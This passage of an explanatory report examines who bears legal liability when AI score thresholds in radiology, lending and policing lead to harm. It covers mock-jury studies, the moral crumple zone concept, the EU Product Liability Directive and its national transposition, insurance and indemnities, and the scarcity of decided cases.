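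### What mock jurors decide

Bernstein and colleagues also studied how Americans judge a radiologist who misses something that AI detects. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, 1,334 adults acted as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table uses the figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

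| What jurors learned about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, an AI flag raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by 16.6 percentage points compared with no AI. An AI miss did not clearly help the radiologist, since the 6.3-point difference could be due to chance. Disclosing that half of the flags were false cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, disclosing error rates reduced the shares by 5.6 and 7.1 points, which could also be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

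In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people expect AI to get everything right, and judge a radiologist who contradicts it less harshly when they learn that it makes mistakes. That is plausible, but the 50% figure could also count against the radiologist, because a flag that is right half the time is a strong reason to look very carefully for a brain bleed. At a threshold of 10%, only 22% of the invented hospital's flags are right, so its doctors would have a better reason to disagree with them.

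*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports a second experiment, which tested whether how the radiologist worked affected the verdict. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose brain scan the AI had correctly flagged for bleeding. The radiologist saw none, and the patient was given a blood thinner and then suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

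The radiologist in the second group looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the lower legal risk. AJMC also notes that the benefit is unknown for cases in which the AI misses the abnormality.

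Evidence from other medical decisions supports the same conclusion. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI treatment recommendation. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts, not juries. The case involved the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable).

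| Participants | Doctor accepted advice to give standard care | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice as similarly reasonable. A doctor who overrides a flag may therefore face the most legal risk when ordinary medical practice also favoured a further test. However, even the lowest of these average ratings was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not generally consider rejecting the advice unreasonable.

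Mock juries are good for comparing versions of a case, because random assignment makes the disputed fact the main difference between the groups. They are much less useful for predicting how often patients would win, because these participants read a short description and did not hear rival experts or debate the case with other jurors. In the cases they read, the patient had already been harmed, so the studies cannot show which way of working harms fewer people.

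The percentage of individuals who side with the patient also differs from the percentage of verdicts the patient would win. In randomly chosen groups of 12 people with the views found in the *Nature Health* study, a majority would initially side with the patient about 94% of the time after one reading and 47% after two. Discussion could then change the result in either direction. In England and Germany, judges normally decide medical negligence cases without a jury, and they might be less affected by the order of the readings.

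Doctors who believe that juries punish them for disagreeing with AI could change their behaviour before any case reaches court. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of needless follow-up. A hospital that kept its threshold at 10% could still send more healthy patients for tests because its doctors had become afraid to clear those the AI flagged.

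### The moral crumple zone

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*, comparing the nearest human operator, who protects the technology by absorbing the blame, to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber car as examples.

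The idea of a crumple zone fits a doctor who has two minutes per case, sees only the words "high risk" and clears someone who turns out to be ill. The hospital chose the threshold, the label and the rota, but the doctor is recorded as having made the decision. The idea fits much less well when the doctor has ten minutes, the full record and real freedom to disagree. If that doctor carelessly clears a patient who is ill, the patient has a fair complaint against the doctor, and calling the doctor a crumple zone would excuse a real mistake.

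The mock-jury studies do not show how common such misplaced blame is. Jurors were harsher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct flag, but the researchers asked them only about the radiologist. They might have blamed the hospital more if given the option. The American prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed mostly rated organisations as more responsible than individuals, although clinicians have an interest in organisations being held responsible.

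Blame and payment can also fall on different people. Vicarious liability often makes the hospital pay for the doctor's negligence, so the doctor may not pay the compensation but may still suffer distress, a damaged reputation or even the loss of a licence. Making the hospital pay therefore solves only part of Elish's problem. But doctors who never had to answer for their mistakes would have less reason to check cases carefully.

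The eight patients whose cases nobody reads have the opposite problem, because no doctor was involved closely enough to be blamed. Their families may not know that the hospital had a score for the patient, let alone that it closed the case because of a threshold. Naming an accountable person helps families find out who made that choice, but only if the hospital tells them it used the system.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

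The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a later update that substantially modifies one can bring it under the new directive.

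The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats AI suppliers, including those that sell access through the cloud, as manufacturers. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For products whose purpose is to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider any failure to do so. The same reasoning could apply to software that detects disease.

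Every useful threshold misses some patients, so one missed patient would not by itself prove a defect. The court would have to decide how many misses the public should expect. The supplier could point to the error rates in its instructions, but the preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as lapses in concentration, so a supplier may need to plan for readers who trust the product's flags too much. An older version is not defective merely because a better one exists.

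A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's and puts it into service. Closing cases without a doctor reading them, when the supplier's instructions require it, would probably count as a substantial modification. The hospital could then owe compensation even if it had not been careless, unless it proved that the defect was in a part of the product that its change had not affected.

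Suppose a faulty update lowers an ill patient's score from 24% to 12%, so the patient gets one reader instead of two, and that doctor carelessly clears them. If the fault and the carelessness both caused the injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. Leaving the final decision to a professional therefore protects the manufacturer less than it might have hoped.

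The directive also helps patients with evidence. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. Courts presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply with that order, or if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that the defect or link is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The patient can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

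The directive does not help most people harmed by a bank or police threshold. It covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A refused loan, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim under the directive. Someone like OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, would still need another legal basis, for example data protection law.

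### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also apply the new rules, unlike the rest of the UK.

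One private party cannot normally sue another under an EU directive until national law gives effect to it. A patient in a country that is late to do this may have to rely on the old rules at first, although courts should interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws will also differ in some ways. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that Germany and several other countries are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland's draft omits it. A supplier might therefore escape liability for an undiscoverable flaw in its scores in Germany, but not in Finland.

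In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify regulation. People with claims that product liability doesn't cover, such as an applicant who loses money because of a carelessly chosen credit threshold, still have to prove fault under ordinary national rules.

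The proposal might not have helped patients much when their doctors had followed AI advice. Berz notes that it treated these cases as no harder than ordinary negligence claims, and rejects that assumption because doctors may be unable to detect faults hidden in the system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act sets duties for suppliers and users, but it does not replace a claim for compensation.

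### Indemnities and insurance

A contract between a supplier and a hospital can change which of them finally pays, but the directive does not let the contract limit the patient's rights. The contract can do this through indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. For example, the supplier might cover losses from faulty updates, while the hospital covers losses from using a threshold outside the tested range.

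A liability cap can make a supplier's indemnity much less valuable. Suppose a faulty update leads to an injury, and a court orders the hospital to pay €800,000 because it failed to notice the fault. If the contract caps the total the hospital can recover from the supplier at €100,000, the hospital must pay the other €700,000 itself. It might have been better off with a smaller discount on the software and a higher cap. An indemnity is also worthless if the supplier has gone bankrupt and has no insurance.

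Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree not to recover compensation from that company. A scanner manufacturer could therefore use a small company's detection model and accept the whole cost of any defect in it. An injured patient could still sue either company. Inside Privacy reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, and that Germany considered its existing contract law sufficient.

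Financial contracts can put the loss on the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive would not change this, because it does not cover purely financial losses. A client who lets an agent make payments when its confidence exceeds a threshold should therefore base that threshold on the full cost of a wrong payment, unless someone else has agreed to share it.

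Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology insurance policies, including the exclusions, against the new rules. A hospital that builds or modifies AI systems has a particular reason to do so, because its medical negligence policy may cover a doctor who misreads a scan but not the hospital's liability as a manufacturer. The hospital should ask its insurer about this before changing a threshold, and keep the reply with the record of the change.

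Insurance can also influence the threshold. An insurer that pays for missed cancers but not for needless scans would prefer a low threshold, even if a higher one were better for patients. But an insurer could also help by charging less to hospitals that test their thresholds and audit unread cases. The hospital should not treat the insurer's preferred threshold as medical advice, since the threshold that minimises compensation may not minimise harm.

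### Few decided cases

Courts seem to have decided few, if any, negligence claims about where someone set an AI system's threshold. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The argument about small risks in *Marriott* is useful, but the case did not involve an AI score. The SCHUFA rulings concern thresholds more directly, but they deal with data protection rather than whether a bank chose its threshold carefully.

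In the South Wales arrest, the operator picked a man who scored far below the threshold for a reasonable match. The Chief Constable settled, so no court ruled on whether ignoring that threshold was negligent or made the arrest unlawful. Penn State notes that most American malpractice claims also settle out of court and out of the public record. These settlements may compensate the claimants, but they give other organisations no ruling to follow.

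Lawsuits also tend to lag behind new technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an American study of one county in which the first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT scans and four years after MRI. AI cases may not follow the same pattern, especially if patients never learn that a threshold affected their care. Alvi Choudhury's claim over his arrest in Southampton could lead to an earlier ruling on police use of AI. If it goes to trial, the court may have to consider whether the police should reveal the threshold, which they have so far kept secret.
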